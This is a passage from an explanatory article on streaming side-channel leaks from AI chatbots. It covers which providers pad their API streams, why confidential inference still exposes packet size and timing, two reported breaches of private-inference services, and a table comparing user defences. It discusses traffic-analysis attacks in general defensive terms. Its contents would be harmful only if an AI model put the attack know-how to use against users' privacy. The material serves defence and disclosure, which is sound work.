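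Mistral announced its padding in August 2025, and OpenAI added padding the same month. McDonald and Bar Or trace OpenAI's change to an update of its Python software that also added GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad its API, but that was already out of date.

Zhang and colleagues most likely recorded OpenAI's API before August, or with the padding switched off. The "obfuscation" field was in use by November 8, 2025. In an exchange recorded that day and published as *complex object streaming*, the first message contains no text from the model but has ten random characters in that field.

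This correction changes one row of the survey, since OpenAI's API now has padding as well as grouping. That padding doesn't protect the chatbots other companies build on the API, so those companies still have to pad their own messages.

### The position in late 2026

OpenAI still pads its streams by default. *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, described the setting in September 2026, and OpenAI still listed it in late November. LangChain's *ChatCompletionStreamOptions* documents the same default for OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, so the padding covers both of the company's text interfaces.

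OpenAI's description doesn't make it entirely clear how strong the padding is. OpenAI says the random characters "normalize payload sizes", which might mean that all messages end up the same size. Microsoft describes the field as text of variable length, which would be the weaker, random kind of padding. OpenAI doesn't publish the rule for choosing the length.

The padding also applies only to what OpenAI calls delta events, the messages that carry new pieces of output. An agent's stream contains other messages too, such as those sent when a web search starts or finishes. OpenAI doesn't mention padding for those, and it doesn't claim to change the timing of any messages.

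Switching the padding off is reasonable for a private link between two data centers, but it would be a mistake for a phone app that connects directly to OpenAI, because the traffic then crosses whatever WiFi network the user is on.

Yandex's *Create a request*, the reference for the Russian provider's OpenAI-format API, includes the same setting. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many model hosts, and Broadcom, whose product is for companies that serve models themselves, don't list one. The streaming settings in OpenRouter's *ChatStreamOptions* and Broadcom's *StreamOptions* concern only usage statistics. Providers can pad without offering a setting, as Cloudflare and Mistral do, but the absence of one gives customers no reason to assume they are protected.

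Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have announced padding for its API. Both group tokens, though probably not for security.

Organizations that run open-source serving software are in a similar position. To test a padded version of vLLM in 2025, Zhang and colleagues had to write the padding themselves. Operators can check whether their message sizes reveal text length by recording a few of their own answers and comparing the size of each message with the length of its text. The best place to record is the user's end of the connection, after every server that might rewrite the stream.

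### Does private inference hide the pattern?

AI companies are also developing what they call private or confidential inference, which is meant to stop the provider itself from reading a conversation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and shielded from whoever runs the machine. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running. The user's software then checks the certificate and encrypts the prompt so that only that code can read it.

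*private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes OpenAI's plan to keep data inaccessible to the provider, even if it has full administrative control of the servers, and compares the plan with systems from Apple, Meta and Google. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published Anthropic's plans in *Confidential Inference Systems* in June 2025. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says the design is meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and the user's data from exposure.

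These projects are at an early stage. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview with no implementation that anyone could deploy, and notes that Google's system is hard to verify because its code is closed. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

Protected hardware controls who can read the text inside the machine, but it doesn't hide the size or timing of a streamed answer, which still has to leave in pieces. A network observer would see the same pattern unless the designers also padded or rescheduled the stream. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk at a 2026 security conference, Tetali lists encryption, confidential computing and attestation (the certificate check) among the technologies involved, but none of these changes the pattern. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic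 will add a defense that changes it is an open question.

Leakage matters more with private inference than with an ordinary service because the provider becomes another observer to guard against. An ordinary provider can already read the conversation, so it doesn't need to study packet sizes. In private inference, the provider isn't supposed to learn what the user wrote, but the encrypted stream still passes through its network. It knows exactly which model is running, can record the traffic with very little noise, and can produce as many labeled examples as it likes. A reseller that relays the encrypted messages is in almost as good a position. To protect users from either, the code inside the protected machine would have to pad the answer before encrypting it.

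Existing services also show that the hardware protects nothing when operators bypass it. Miller describes two breaches reported in November 2026. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that skipped the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected environment through an administrative function that had no password. Neither attack involved traffic patterns, and either could have exposed far more than a classifier can infer from those patterns.

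### What users can do

When Microsoft announced Whisper Leak, it advised worried users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, prefer providers that have added protections, and choose non-streaming modes. Running a model on one's own computer is a further option. Each measure works against different observers:

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | What remains exposed |
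|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Which service the user contacts | The local network and the internet provider | Sizes and timing, and everything the VPN operator can see |
| Non-streaming mode | The size and timing of each piece | Anyone on the network path | Total size and total time |
| Provider with padding | Most of the detail in message sizes | Anyone between the user and that provider | Timing |
| Private inference | The text | The provider | Sizes and timing, unless the service pads |
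| Local model | The whole exchange | The network, the provider and fellow customers | Any web searches the model makes |

A VPN encrypts all of a user's traffic a second time and sends it through the VPN company's server. Someone on the same WiFi then sees a connection to the VPN instead of the AI service. Other traffic sent through the VPN also makes it harder to find where an answer starts and stops. But a VPN normally forwards packets as they arrive, so much of the pattern survives, and Alhazbi and colleagues could still tell models apart when the traffic went through a VPN.

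The VPN company can also see what the internet provider could see before, including the customer's address, the AI service, and the size and timing of the packets. This is an improvement for someone who distrusts a café or a national internet provider more than the VPN company. An observer close to the AI service can still record the traffic, but sees the VPN's address instead of the user's.

Non-streaming mode is the stronger measure against network observers, for the same reasons as complete buffering. It is mostly a choice for developers, who can set it in the API. It protects the user only if the application also delivers the whole answer at once. An application that collects the complete answer from the API and then sends it to the browser word by word for appearance reintroduces part of the leak.

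Choosing a provider that pads its messages helps only if the user connects to that provider directly. Someone using a clinic's chatbot can't tell from the provider's name whether the clinic's server pads its messages, and would have to ask the clinic.

Running a model on the same device that displays the answer prevents leaks to network observers because the answer never crosses a network. It also protects users from other customers of the same provider, which a VPN and padding do not. If a family or office runs the model on one computer and reaches it from others over WiFi, the tokens cross a network again, probably without padding. Models that fit on a laptop are also generally less capable than the large commercial ones.
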